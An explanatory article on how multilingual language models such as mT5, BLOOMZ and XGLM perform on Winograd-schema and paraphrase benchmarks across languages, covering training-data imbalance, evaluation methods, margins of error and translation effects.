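# How language model performance on Winograd and paraphrase benchmarks varies across languages

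## Multilingual models and how they are tested

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these estimates:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where x₁ to x_T are the tokens in order. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, which sets its parameters, the numbers that determine the estimates. A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages and uses the same parameters and the same stock of tokens for all of them.

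A multilingual model does not work equally well in every language. Researchers measure the differences with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, that exist in several languages. In some, the model must decide which of two people or things an ambiguous pronoun refers to (Winograd schemas), and in others, whether two similar sentences mean the same thing (paraphrase identification). The gap between a model's English score and its score in another language can be large. Interpreting that gap requires knowing what text the model learned from and how the testers obtained its answers, and early multilingual models differed a good deal in both.

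### The models

Google researchers built mT5 as a multilingual version of T5, an English model. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *mT5* that roughly 80% of the world's people do not speak English. Until then, much of the response had been to train dozens of separate models, one per language. mT5 covers 101 languages and comes in five sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the whole input, and its decoder writes the output token by token. During training, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens, in spans averaging three tokens, and the model learned to fill the gaps.

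The other models have only a decoder and learn to predict the next token from those before it, as OpenAI's GPT-3 does. XGLM, from Meta AI, covers 30 languages and has up to 7.5 billion parameters. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) tested it so widely that it became the usual comparison for later developers' models. One of these was mGPT, which covers 61 languages and has versions with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. *mGPT* (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2022) aimed to cover languages that earlier developers had passed over, especially those of the former Soviet states and of small peoples in Russia. The model's languages therefore include Tuvan, Yakut and Buryat, though not Chinese.

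BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, is by far the largest model in the group. BigScience, an open collaboration with over 1,200 registered participants, trained it on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the natural languages were chosen. The project began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then expanded from Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages and from Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. It then let any group of three or more fluent participants add a language if they would select its sources and guide the processing. The final list therefore reflects who volunteered as well as how widely languages are spoken. It includes 21 Niger-Congo languages but not German, Japanese, Korean or Russian, which matters when a benchmark includes one of those four.

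In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) trained BLOOM and mT5 further on a large mixture of tasks written as instructions, such as translating a sentence or answering a question. This procedure, called multitask finetuning, turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ and mT5 into mT0. The mixture covers 46 languages and is 39% English.

| Model | Design | Natural languages | Largest version | Tokens processed in initial training |
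|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | encoder-decoder | 101 | 13 billion parameters | about 1 trillion |
| XGLM | decoder only | 30 | 7.5 billion | up to 500 billion |
| mGPT | decoder only | 61 | 13 billion | 400 billion |
| BLOOM | decoder only | 46 | 176 billion | 366 billion |

These models are no longer state of the art, as newer ones train on more and better text and use computing power more efficiently. Their published results are still useful because the developers also disclosed the training languages and, for most of the models, the amount of text in each language, so readers can compare scores with the training data.

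### How unequal the training text is

Xue and colleagues built mC4, the training corpus for mT5, from web pages in 71 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used an automatic detector to sort the pages by language. The corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 2.733 trillion, about 43%, are English. Russian is second with 713 billion. Swahili has 1 billion and Yoruba, a West African language, has 50 million, so the corpus contains more than 50,000 English tokens for each Yoruba token.

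Languages are called high-resource or low-resource according to how much digital text is available for training. The line between the two is a convention and shifts with the corpus. Lin and colleagues placed Swahili in their low-resource group and Basque in the extremely low-resource group below it, but BLOOM's corpus holds about ten times as much Basque as Swahili. That corpus is at least as unequal as mC4, with about 0.4 gigabytes for the 21 Niger-Congo languages combined and 485 for English. The journal version of the paper, BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024), adds that byte counts overstate the amount of text in non-Latin scripts, because the standard encoding uses more bytes for each of their characters.

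Developers can soften the imbalance by showing the model text from small languages more often than its natural share would warrant. Xue and colleagues call the choice a zero-sum game. If the model sees a small language too often it may overfit, which means learning the particular texts instead of the language, and every example spent there is one fewer for the large languages. Their rule for the probability of drawing a training example from language L is

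p(L) ∝ |L|^α

where |L| is the number of examples available in that language. With α = 1, each language appears in proportion to its text. With α = 0, all languages appear equally often. They settled on α = 0.3.

mC4 has 3,067 million English pages and about 0.05 million Yoruba pages, a ratio of roughly 60,000 to 1. Raising that ratio to the power 0.3 reduces it to about 27 to 1. The published shares of training examples, 5.67% for English and 0.20% for Yoruba, give a ratio of 28 to 1. Rounding in the Yoruba page count can account for the difference between 27 and 28.

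The rule cannot add text to the corpus. mT5 processed about a trillion tokens in training, so a share of 0.20% comes to about 2 billion tokens of Yoruba, if its examples are as long as those in other languages. The corpus holds only 0.05 billion tokens of Yoruba, so training repeated the same text about forty times. By the same arithmetic, training used about 2% of the available English and did not need to repeat any of it.

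Xue and colleagues checked their choice of α on XNLI, a benchmark in fifteen languages in which a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the 1.2-billion-parameter mT5, increasing α to 0.7 raised accuracy in Russian from 81.5% to 82.8% but lowered it in Swahili from 75.4% to 70.6%, and the average fell from 81.1% to 80.7%. Lowering α to 0.2 also reduced the average to 80.7%, though Urdu improved slightly. A developer's sampling choice can therefore change a low-resource language's score by several points while barely changing the average.

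A multilingual model's languages also share its parameters, which can lower its performance in each one. On an English reading test, the 580-million-parameter mT5 scored 89.6 and its English-only counterpart T5 scored 92.1, but the largest versions were closer, at 95.6 and 96.2. XGLM fell further behind, trailing a GPT-3 of similar size by 10.9% on average over eight English tasks. But it was also trained on much less English, about 163 billion tokens against close to 300 billion, so the number of languages cannot explain the whole gap.

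### Ways of testing

Finetuning, the oldest procedure in use, means training a model further on labelled examples of one task. These examples are plentiful in English but scarce in other languages, so researchers often finetune on English alone and then test in the other languages. This is called zero-shot transfer because the model has seen no examples of the task in the test language, though it has read ordinary text in that language. With this method, the largest mT5 model scored 91.6% on XNLI in English and 80.3% in Swahili.

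A variant called translate-train adds machine translations of the English examples in every language of the test. With these, the same pretrained model scored 92.7% in English and 84.3% in Swahili, narrowing the gap from 11.3 points to 8.4. Researchers can also translate the test questions into English for an English model to answer. Lin and colleagues found this method hard to beat. On the Urdu part of XNLI, XGLM scored 41.9% when tested directly in Urdu, while an English model scored 48.7% on translated questions. They cautioned that such results may overstate how well the method works, because the Urdu questions were themselves translated from English, and translation systems handle translated text unusually well.

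Prompting requires no finetuning. In zero-shot prompting, the tester writes the question into a template and the model continues or completes it, with no worked examples and no training for the task. For XNLI, Lin and colleagues joined the two sentences with ", right?" and one of the words "Yes", "Also" or "No", which stood for the three possible relations. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts several solved examples before the question. Neither method changes the model's parameters. "Zero-shot" can therefore mean either zero-shot transfer or zero-shot prompting, and scores from one cannot be used to predict scores from the other. On XNLI, the 13-billion-parameter mT5 averaged 85.0% across languages in zero-shot transfer, while mGPT, with the same number of parameters, averaged 42.6% in zero-shot prompting. Most of the difference is probably due to the thousands of labelled English examples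 that mT5 had seen. There is no prompted score for mT5 to compare with mGPT's because, as Sutawika and colleagues note, a model that has only learned to fill gaps is not suitable for evaluation until it is finetuned.

When a model is tested by prompting, its score can also depend on the language of the template. Lin and colleagues compared templates on 400 XNLI questions per language. On the Chinese questions, an English template gave 48.5%, while a Chinese template written by a native speaker gave 33.5%, no better than guessing. On the Spanish questions, the Spanish template did better, with 46.2% against 37.5% for the English one. The number of solved examples that fit in a prompt also varies by language. XGLM can take in 2,048 tokens, and its tokenizer cuts some languages into smaller fragments, so about 48 XNLI examples fit in English but only 37 in Hindi.

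BLOOMZ and mT0 fall between finetuning and prompting. They are finetuned to follow instructions on many tasks, and researchers then prompt them with a kind of task that was not in the training mixture. The instructions used in training still affect the results. BLOOMZ, whose training instructions were in English, scored 53.0% on XNLI with English prompts and 40.4% with prompts that people had translated into the language of the question.

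### Choosing an answer and the chance level

A finetuned mT5 writes out its answer as text. With prompted models, researchers usually avoid free-form answers and compare probabilities instead. They insert each possible answer into the template, let the model compute how probable the result is, and count the most probable version as the model's choice. The calculation uses logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum:

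score(answer) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + …

For mGPT, Shliazhko and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens. For XGLM, Lin and colleagues divided the sum by the number of tokens and left out any opening words that all the candidates shared. The choice of method can change which answer is selected. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The shorter answer has the higher sum (−3.2 against −3.7), but the longer one has the higher average (−0.9 against −1.6). The effect may differ across languages, because the same word may be one token in English and several in a low-resource language.

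Scores on multiple-choice tests should also be compared with chance level, the score a model would get by guessing or by always giving the same answer. Random guessing gives 50% with two options and 33.3% with three, as in XNLI. Chance level is higher when the correct answers are unevenly distributed. If 55 of 100 correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 55%. mGPT's 42.6% on XNLI is therefore about nine points above chance, and its average fell to chance level, 33.3%, when Shliazhko and colleagues put sixteen solved examples before each question.

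A model that scores at chance may still have some of the ability being tested. Sutawika and colleagues found that BLOOM averaged close to chance on all three kinds of task, which they attributed to the lack of worked examples and to untuned prompts. After multitask finetuning on 13 billion tokens, less than 4% of the amount it had already been trained on, the same model did clearly better on kinds of task that the finetuning had left out. It presumably had some of this ability before, but the first test did not bring it out. Scores near chance also can't show which language a model handles better. If it scores 51% in English and 49% in Swahili on a two-choice test, it has shown no ability in either, and the two-point gap is not evidence that it is better at English.

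## Winograd schemas in several languages

A Winograd schema is a pair of almost identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to different things. *It's All in the Heads* (Tikhonov and Ryabinin, 2021) uses a well-known example: "The town councilors refused to give the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilors, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. Grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about why officials refuse permits to choose the right one.

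*Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) lists four conditions for a valid schema. The two sentences differ only in one word, or in two or three consecutive words. Each contains a pronoun with at least two grammatically possible referents, and human readers reliably pick one of them. The correct referent changes from one sentence to the other. Simple methods, such as counting which words tend to occur together, do not find the correct referent. Davis gives a pair that fails this last condition, in which women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, or because they were carcinogenic. Pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, so the reader needs no further reasoning.

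The pairing also prevents a model from scoring above chance with a fixed preference. A model that always chooses the councilors gets one sentence right and the other wrong, for a score of 50%. In 2012, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made of such sentences. In 2016, Davis still assumed that nobody who knew the field would expect a program to pass. Language models then improved so quickly that a 2022 history of the English test is titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

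### What changes in another language

Even a correct translation can give away a schema's answer, because pronouns carry more information in some languages than in others. In the original version of the councilors example, from Terry Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis, the people who wanted the permit were women. As Davis recounts, Winograd's point was that a French translator must write *ils*, the masculine "they", for the councilmen and *elles*, the feminine, for the women. A translation program therefore has to solve the schema before it can choose the pronoun. But a model that reads the French sentence can get the answer from the pronoun alone, since *elles* can only mean the women. In the book published in 1972, Winograd changed the women to demonstrators. A French translator can use the masculine *manifestants* for them, so that *ils* fits both groups.

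French objects also have grammatical gender, so the problem affects schemas without people. Another standard pair concerns a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or too small. In French the trophy is masculine (*le trophée*) and the suitcase feminine (*la valise*). The "too large" version ends in *parce qu'il est trop grand* and the "too small" version in *parce qu'elle est trop petite*, so both the pronoun and the adjective reveal the answer. A translator can restore the ambiguity by replacing the suitcase with a masculine container, such as *le carton* (a cardboard box), but the French item then describes a slightly different situation from the English one and may be easier or harder.

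Spanish and Italian speakers often omit subject pronouns. Davis found that Google Translate did the same when it translated "The girls sang a song and they danced" into either language. In Spanish, the trophy sentence can end in *porque es demasiado grande*, "because is too large", which leaves no pronoun to ask about. The adjective *grande* has the same form for both genders, so this half of the schema is still ambiguous. The other half needs *pequeña*, "small" in the feminine, which shows that the adjective describes the suitcase.

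Gender can also create schemas that English lacks, so no one language makes all schemas easier. The French words for "his" and "her" agree with the thing owned, not the owner. Sentences in which a man lifts a girl onto his shoulders or onto her bunk bed are therefore unambiguous in English but form a proper schema in French. In German, *ihre Mutter* can mean "her mother" or "their mother". Davis uses this ambiguity in a pair of sentences about Marie, who finds five abandoned kittens in a cellar. The mother is the kittens' in the sentence where she is dead, and Marie's in the one where she is displeased.

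Such clues are also stronger in some languages than in others. Native speakers and experts told Davis that a masculine pronoun for a group of women is jarringly wrong in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, but common in spoken Hebrew and Arabic. In 2016, three machine translation systems that Davis tried used the masculine *ils* for the girls who danced, so a French benchmark made with those systems would have contained sentences whose grammar contradicted the intended answer.

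Translators also have to recheck the fourth condition, since word associations depend on the language. In *Schémas Winograd en français*, Amsili and Seminck (2017) adapted the English list into French. They found that simple statistical methods did not solve the adapted schemas and that the people they tested saw little ambiguity in them.

### How XWinograd was built

By 2021, researchers in several countries had produced collections like this one, each in its own format. Tikhonov and Ryabinin combined them in XWinograd, which they called XWINO. For English they used the 285 questions of the original challenge, a version of it from the SuperGLUE collection of language tests, and Definite Pronoun Resolution, a separate set of similar sentences published in 2012. The Russian items came from a Russian counterpart of SuperGLUE, and the Chinese ones from a short list on the challenge's website.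 The French items came from the first such collection in French, which Amsili and Seminck described in *A Google-Proof Collection of French Winograd Schemas* (2017).

Every item in XWinograd consists of a sentence, a pronoun and two candidate answers. The pronoun and both candidates must appear verbatim in the sentence. Tikhonov and Ryabinin split questions with three or more candidates into several two-way questions. They corrected small mismatches by hand, such as a missing article, a typo or a capital letter, and dropped items that they could not convert without rewriting. They also left out Mandarinograd, a larger Chinese collection, because it contains questions in place of pronouns.

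| Language | Items before filtering | Items kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,605 | 2,325 | 89% |
| Japanese | 1,886 | 959 | 51% |
| Russian | 569 | 315 | 55% |
| Portuguese | 285 | 263 | 92% |
| French | 214 | 83 | 39% |
| Chinese | 18 | 16 | 89% |

French lost the largest share of its items. Contractions could explain some of this. For example, the candidate *le facteur*, "the postman", does not appear word for word in a sentence that contains *au facteur*, "to the postman". The remaining French items are those that fit the format, and they may not be typical of the original 214. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff and colleagues later added schemas from CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, raising the number of Chinese items from 16 to 504. Chinese scores from before and after that change are based on almost entirely different questions.

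The items in different languages are not translations of one another, even though some share an origin. *Thai Winograd Schemas* (Artkaew, 2024) lists the Portuguese collection as a one-to-one translation of the original challenge. Only 285 of the English part's 2,605 unfiltered items came directly from that challenge. English and Portuguese scores therefore mostly measure performance on different questions.

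In test scores, a difference in difficulty between two languages' schemas looks just like a difference in the model's language ability. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy schemas and 60% of hard ones correctly in every language. If 70% of the items in one language are easy, it scores 81% there. If only 30% are easy in another, it scores 69%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the choice of items. Muennighoff and colleagues found that BLOOMZ did better in languages with more training text on two other benchmarks, but the pattern was less consistent on XWinograd. They suggested that some XWinograd language subsets may be harder than others.

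### From chance level to finetuned encoders

Tikhonov and Ryabinin tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R-Large on XWinograd. Both models learn by filling in hidden words, as mT5 does, but they are encoders and have no decoder for writing text. In the simplest test, the researchers hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two candidates in its place.

Multilingual BERT scored between 50.2% and 53.6% in every language except Chinese, little better than guessing. XLM-R-Large scored between 56.6% and 61.7% in the same five languages, with Japanese highest and English second. In Chinese, Multilingual BERT scored 31.3% and XLM-R-Large scored 56.3%, a difference of only four questions (5 and 9 correct out of 16).

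Finetuning on schemas helped XLM-R much more. Tikhonov and Ryabinin trained it on the English items to give the right candidate a higher probability than the wrong one, then tested it zero-shot in the other languages. It scored 81.4% in Japanese, 74.8% in Russian, 74.3% in Portuguese, 72.5% in Chinese and 70.6% in French. When they trained it on the small French set instead, it reached only 59.6% in English. Multilingual BERT stayed at about 51% even after training on English.

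The higher scores may overstate how well the skill transfers across languages. Several collections are based on the same English schemas, so a test may include translations of items the model saw in English during training. The model could then recall the answers without working out what the pronouns refer to.

The researchers also looked for which of XLM-R's 384 attention heads help it resolve pronouns. Each head computes how strongly one word in a sentence draws on another. They trained a simple classifier on English to choose the referent from the strength of the links between the pronoun and the two candidates. In the other languages, it averaged 66.7% with all the heads, 66.3% with only the five that ranked highest across the six languages, and 63.9% with five random heads. Another method, which needs no classifier, counts how many heads favour each candidate. It scored 65.6% with the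 five selected heads and 56.6% with random ones.

These results suggest that XLM-R resolves pronouns with largely the same mechanism in each language. But the evidence is weaker than it first looks, because the researchers chose the five heads using labelled items from all six languages, including the ones they then tested on.

### mGPT, XGLM and BLOOM

To test a decoder model on a schema, the tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compares the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. In the councilors example, one sentence ends with the councilors fearing violence and the other with the demonstrators fearing it. The prompt is just the sentence, so the tester doesn't have to choose a language for instructions. Shliazhko and colleagues tested mGPT and XGLM this way, with and without solved examples, and averaged the scores across languages.

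| Model | No examples | One | Four | Sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 56.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| mGPT, 13 billion | 59.3% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| XGLM, 1.7 billion | 54.2% | 58.0% | 57.9% | not reported |
| XGLM, 7.5 billion | 59.2% | 63.7% | 64.2% | not reported |

Without examples, the larger versions of mGPT and XGLM scored the same. Four examples raised XGLM's score by 5 points and mGPT's by 2.5, but with sixteen examples mGPT's score returned to its no-example level. Both models scored clearly above chance but got more than a third of the questions wrong. The averages do not show whether the errors were mainly in particular languages.

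Muennighoff and colleagues tested BLOOM differently from these much smaller models, so its near-chance average does not show that it was worse at resolving pronouns. They picked five English instruction prompts at random, without tuning them, and took the median of the five scores in each language. The form of the question can affect scores on Winograd schemas. Tikhonov and Ryabinin cite earlier work in which performance rose by up to 6 points when researchers presented the task as a multiple-choice question instead of a yes-or-no decision about each candidate.

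### BLOOMZ and mT0 language by language

After multitask finetuning, the same kind of instruction prompt gave much better results. BigScience published scores for each language on its model cards, the description pages for downloadable models. These include *bloomz* for the largest BLOOMZ, *mt0-xl* for the 3.7-billion-parameter mT0, and a card for the 13-billion-parameter mT0.

The scores on the model cards are higher than those in the research paper. Muennighoff, who evaluated the models, added a note to the BLOOMZ card saying that its scores come from the best prompt for each language, and the card for the larger mT0 has the same note. The paper's averages are based on the median prompt. Over English, French, Portuguese and Chinese, BLOOMZ averages 68.1% on its card and 60.1% in the paper, while the larger mT0 averages 78.7% and 70.5%. Using the best prompt instead of the median thus raises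 the averages by about 8 points, which is more than most of the differences between languages in the table below.

| Language | Items | BLOOMZ, 176 billion | mT0, 3.7 billion | mT0, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,325 | 69.1% ± 1.9 | 61.9% ± 2.0 | 81.3% ± 1.6 |
| Japanese | 959 | 59.6% ± 3.1 | 60.3% ± 3.1 | 78.6% ± 2.6 |
| Chinese | 504 | 70.2% ± 4.0 | 62.9% ± 4.2 | 77.4% ± 3.7 |
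| Russian | 315 | 61.0% ± 5.4 | 59.0% ± 5.4 | 76.5% ± 4.7 |
| Portuguese | 263 | 64.3% ± 5.8 | 66.2% ± 5.7 | 78.0% ± 5.0 |
| French | 83 | 68.7% ± 10.0 | 59.0% ± 10.6 | 78.3% ± 8.9 |

The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins for sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of items. If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the margin is approximately

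margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

BLOOMZ's reported score of 68.67% in French means 57 correct answers out of 83. Its score of 69.08% in English means 1,606 out of 2,325. The margins are

French: 1.96 × √(0.687 × 0.313 / 83) ≈ 0.100, or 10 points

English: 1.96 × √(0.691 × 0.309 / 2,325) ≈ 0.019, or 2 points

BLOOMZ's French and English scores are almost equal, but on a larger set of similar French schemas it might plausibly score anywhere from 59% to 79%. The difference between the two scores also has a margin of error of about 10 points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The data are therefore consistent with a French score well below or well above the English one. This calculation treats the items as independent, but many are two halves of the same schema, so the true margins could be somewhat larger or smaller.

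BLOOMZ scored lower than in English by more than the margin of the difference only in Japanese and Russian, both of which BLOOM's developers had left out of its training. The larger mT0 scored lower in all five other languages than in English, but none of the gaps exceeds its margin. Across those languages combined, it answered 1,655 of 2,124 items correctly, or 77.9%, which is 3.4 points below English with a margin of 2.4. A small gap between the English part and the rest is therefore probably real, but XWinograd cannot show whether it reflects the languages or the difficulty of the items.

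Scores may depend heavily on which items a test uses. The cards also give results for WinoGrande, an English collection of about 44,000 crowdsourced sentences in the same style. The larger mT0 scored 81.3% on the English part of XWinograd but only 63.4% on WinoGrande, while BLOOMZ scored 69.1% and 59.3%. The larger mT0's scores thus differ by 18 points between two English tests of the same skill, but by less than 5 across the six languages of XWinograd.

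Reporting only the best prompt's score inflates results most for the languages with the fewest items. If five equally good prompts made independent errors, the best would score about 1.16 standard errors above their average by luck alone. That is about 6 points on 83 French items and 1 point on 2,325 English ones. The real effect is smaller because all five prompts use the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

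### The Thai schemas

Matched items remove much of this uncertainty. Artkaew had professional translators put all 285 questions of the original challenge into Thai, and three native speakers reviewed the results. The translators changed names, so that Paul and George became Mana and Piti, and replaced expressions that sounded unnatural. They ran into some of the problems described above. In one schema, "they" can mean either the readers of Paul's books or the books, but Thai speakers rarely use one pronoun for both people and objects, so the translators used a word closer to "those". In a schema about a game of tag, in which one boy is "it", they left out "it" because "he was" is enough in Thai.

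Artkaew also made a more literal Thai version by correcting Google Translate's output by hand, and tested seven models on the English and both Thai versions. Typhoon is built for Thai, and Command R+ is a multilingual model from Cohere.

| Tested | English | Thai, adapted | Thai, literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 76.5% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.6% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Command R+ | 87.0% | 61.8% | 64.9% |
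| Claude 3 Sonnet | 80.7% | 66.7% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.9% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.2% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| Typhoon | 58.6% | 56.1% | 53.3% |
| People | 92% | 88% | not tested |

With 285 items, the margin of error on a Thai score is about 5 or 6 points. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were no better than chance in Thai, and it is uncertain whether GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus did better. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Command R+, the drop from English to Thai was much larger than the margin of error. Typhoon had the smallest drop, 2.5 points, but only because it did poorly in both languages. Adapting names and idioms made little difference. Three models did better on the literal version and four on the adapted one, always by less than 5 points.

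Part of the drop may come from the translation, since the 30 Thai speakers averaged 88% on the test, against 92% for English speakers in an earlier study. That four-point difference is too small to explain GPT-4's 17.5-point drop. Artkaew suggests that the models may also have seen the English questions during training. The original schemas had been online for years, and a model that had memorized their answers would show a gap even if it were equally capable in both languages.

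Because each Thai question has an English counterpart, Artkaew could also check whether the models failed on the same questions in both languages. Most of the weaker models got more than half of the questions they missed in English wrong in Thai too. Artkaew reads this as a sign of a general weakness in common sense. But GPT-3.5 got 47% of all Thai questions wrong, so an overlap of nearly half would be expected by chance.

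The two strongest models were GPT-4 (2023) and Claude 3 Opus (2024). GPT-4 made 17 errors in English and 67 in Thai, and fewer than 40% of the English errors recurred in Thai. At least 61 of its Thai errors were therefore on questions it had answered correctly in English. By the same calculation, so were at least 50 of Claude 3 Opus's 58 Thai errors. Most of the two models' errors in Thai thus had to do with the language of the question, or with familiarity with the English version, rather than with schemas too hard for them in any language.

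## Paraphrase identification in several languages

In paraphrase identification, a model reads two sentences and decides whether they mean the same thing. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) illustrates why this is difficult. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "flights to Florida from NYC" but not "flights from Florida to New York", even though the last phrase contains every word of the first.

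The best-known multilingual test of this skill, PAWS-X, consists of such pairs in seven languages. It is a parallel benchmark, meaning the pairs in each language are translations of the same English originals. A model may score lower in one language of XWinograd simply because the questions in that language are harder, whereas in PAWS-X that can happen only if the translation made them harder.

### Why matching words fails

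A bag-of-words method is a simple way to compare two sentences. It counts how often each word occurs in each sentence and measures how similar the counts are. The name reflects the fact that the method ignores word order. The two phrases about flights between New York and Florida have identical counts, so the method gives them the same similarity score as two identical phrases.

Earlier collections rarely tested models on sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. Quora Question Pairs contains 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases. A model trained on this collection can therefore do well by assuming that questions with the same words have the same meaning.

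Zhang and colleagues built PAWS to contain many pairs for which this assumption fails. They altered sentences from Quora and Wikipedia with a program that swapped words of the same type, such as two adjectives or two place names, and used a language model to keep the result natural. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Most of these swaps changed the meaning (88% of those from Wikipedia). They also machine-translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which changed the wording but kept the meaning in about 95% of pairs. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

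After finetuning on the older collection, Quora Question Pairs, the English encoder BERT scored 90.5% on other pairs from that collection but 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "yes" would get that score. BERT apparently answered "yes" to almost all of them. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's score rose to 85.0%. A bag-of-words model given the same extra data improved from 29.0% to 30.0%.

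### How PAWS-X was made

In *PAWS-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) extended the Wikipedia part of PAWS to French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Repeating the word-swapping procedure would have required high-quality word-labelling programs in all six languages, so they had the English pairs translated instead. They gave 4,000 randomly chosen pairs, half for testing and half for development, to professional translators who were native speakers. The translators could not translate a few sentences, which left between 1,946 test pairs (Japanese) and 1,999 (Spanish). Each translated pair kept the label of its English original, and 45.4% of the test pairs are paraphrases. The researchers used machine translation for the 49,401 training pairs.

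The translators saw each sentence on its own, so that one half of a pair would not influence the other. As a result, names sometimes differ within a pair. In one English pair, a character called Derek must either defeat Slovak or become Slovak. The German version has *Slovak* in the first sentence and *Slowake*, the word for a person from Slovakia, in the second. In another pair, the Four Rivers Council and the Audubon Council merge to form the Shawnee Trails Council. One Chinese sentence leaves all three names in English, while the other translates them and adds the English in parentheses. A model must know that the names match to recognize this pair as a paraphrase, and that has little to do with word order.

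Other faults come from the English originals. The translators had to skip fragments such as "Park Green took over No", but some garbled sentences stayed in. In one pair, "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill" is labeled a paraphrase of "Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea". This is one of the 32 test pairs (1.6%) that Yang and colleagues' best model got wrong in all seven languages. Faulty originals like this one lower every language's score, while inconsistent names can lower some languages' scores more than others and so add to the language gap.

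All seven languages in PAWS-X are high-resource. Korean has the least text of the seven in mC4, the corpus used to pretrain mT5, but its 26 billion tokens are 26 times as many as Swahili has. PAWS-X can therefore measure gaps among high-resource languages but provides no evidence about low-resource ones.

### Finetuned models

Xue and colleagues finetuned mT5 on the English training pairs and tested it in all seven languages. They list the results next to those of two older encoders, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. The last row is for the largest mT5, finetuned on both the English pairs and their machine translations.

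| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 94.0% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 77.0% | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| XLM-R | 94.7% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 82.3% | 78.7% | 79.0% |
| mT5, 300 million parameters | 92.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 77.9% | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| mT5, 13 billion | 96.3% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 83.9% |
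| mT5, 13 billion, with translated training data | 96.1% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 94.2% | 89.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% |

With about 2,000 pairs per language, the sampling margin is roughly 1 point for a score of 96% and 1.6 points for a score of 84%. The largest mT5's 12-point gap between English and Korean far exceeds these margins. The differences among German, Spanish and French are well within them, as is the difference between Japanese and Korean.

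The models differ much less in English than in the other languages. The largest mT5 scores 4 points higher than the smallest in English and 10 points higher in Korean. Multilingual BERT scores higher than the smallest mT5 in English but lower in Korean, so a finetuned model's English score is a poor guide to its performance in other languages.

Translated training data helped the largest mT5 most in the languages where it was weakest. Korean gained 4 points, Japanese 2.5 and Chinese 1.8, while German and English barely changed, and the gap between English and Korean fell from 12.4 points to 8.2. But the same data made the smallest mT5 worse in every language, and its English score fell from 92.2% to 87.9%. Perhaps the smallest model didn't have the capacity to learn the task from seven languages at once.

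Small differences between these scores may not be repeatable. Yang and colleagues had also finetuned multilingual BERT on the English pairs and reported 82.2% in German, 3.5 points below the figure in the table. They found Korean slightly ahead of Japanese, at 71.7% and 70.5%, the reverse of the order in the table. But in both sets of results, the scores for the three East Asian languages are well below those for the three European ones.

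### Why the East Asian scores are lower

Yang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that their machine translation system worked better for European languages than for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The second is that these three languages differ more from English in grammar and in how they write names. The German *Slowake*, for instance, looks much more like "Slovak" than the Chinese characters do.

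Their own results for multilingual BERT help to separate the two. The table below averages them over each group of three languages.

| Procedure | German, Spanish, French | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetune on English, test in each language | 84.5% | 72.7% | 11.8 points |
| Finetune on English, translate the test pairs into English | 88.8% | 75.7% | 13.1 points |
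| Finetune on English and on translations into all six languages | 90.2% | 84.1% | 6.1 points |

The first procedure, zero-shot transfer, uses no machine translation, so the quality of the translation system cannot explain its 11.8-point difference. Distance from English is a more plausible cause, although inconsistencies in the professional translations may contribute. Adding machine-translated training pairs roughly halved the difference, even though the East Asian translations were probably worse than the others.

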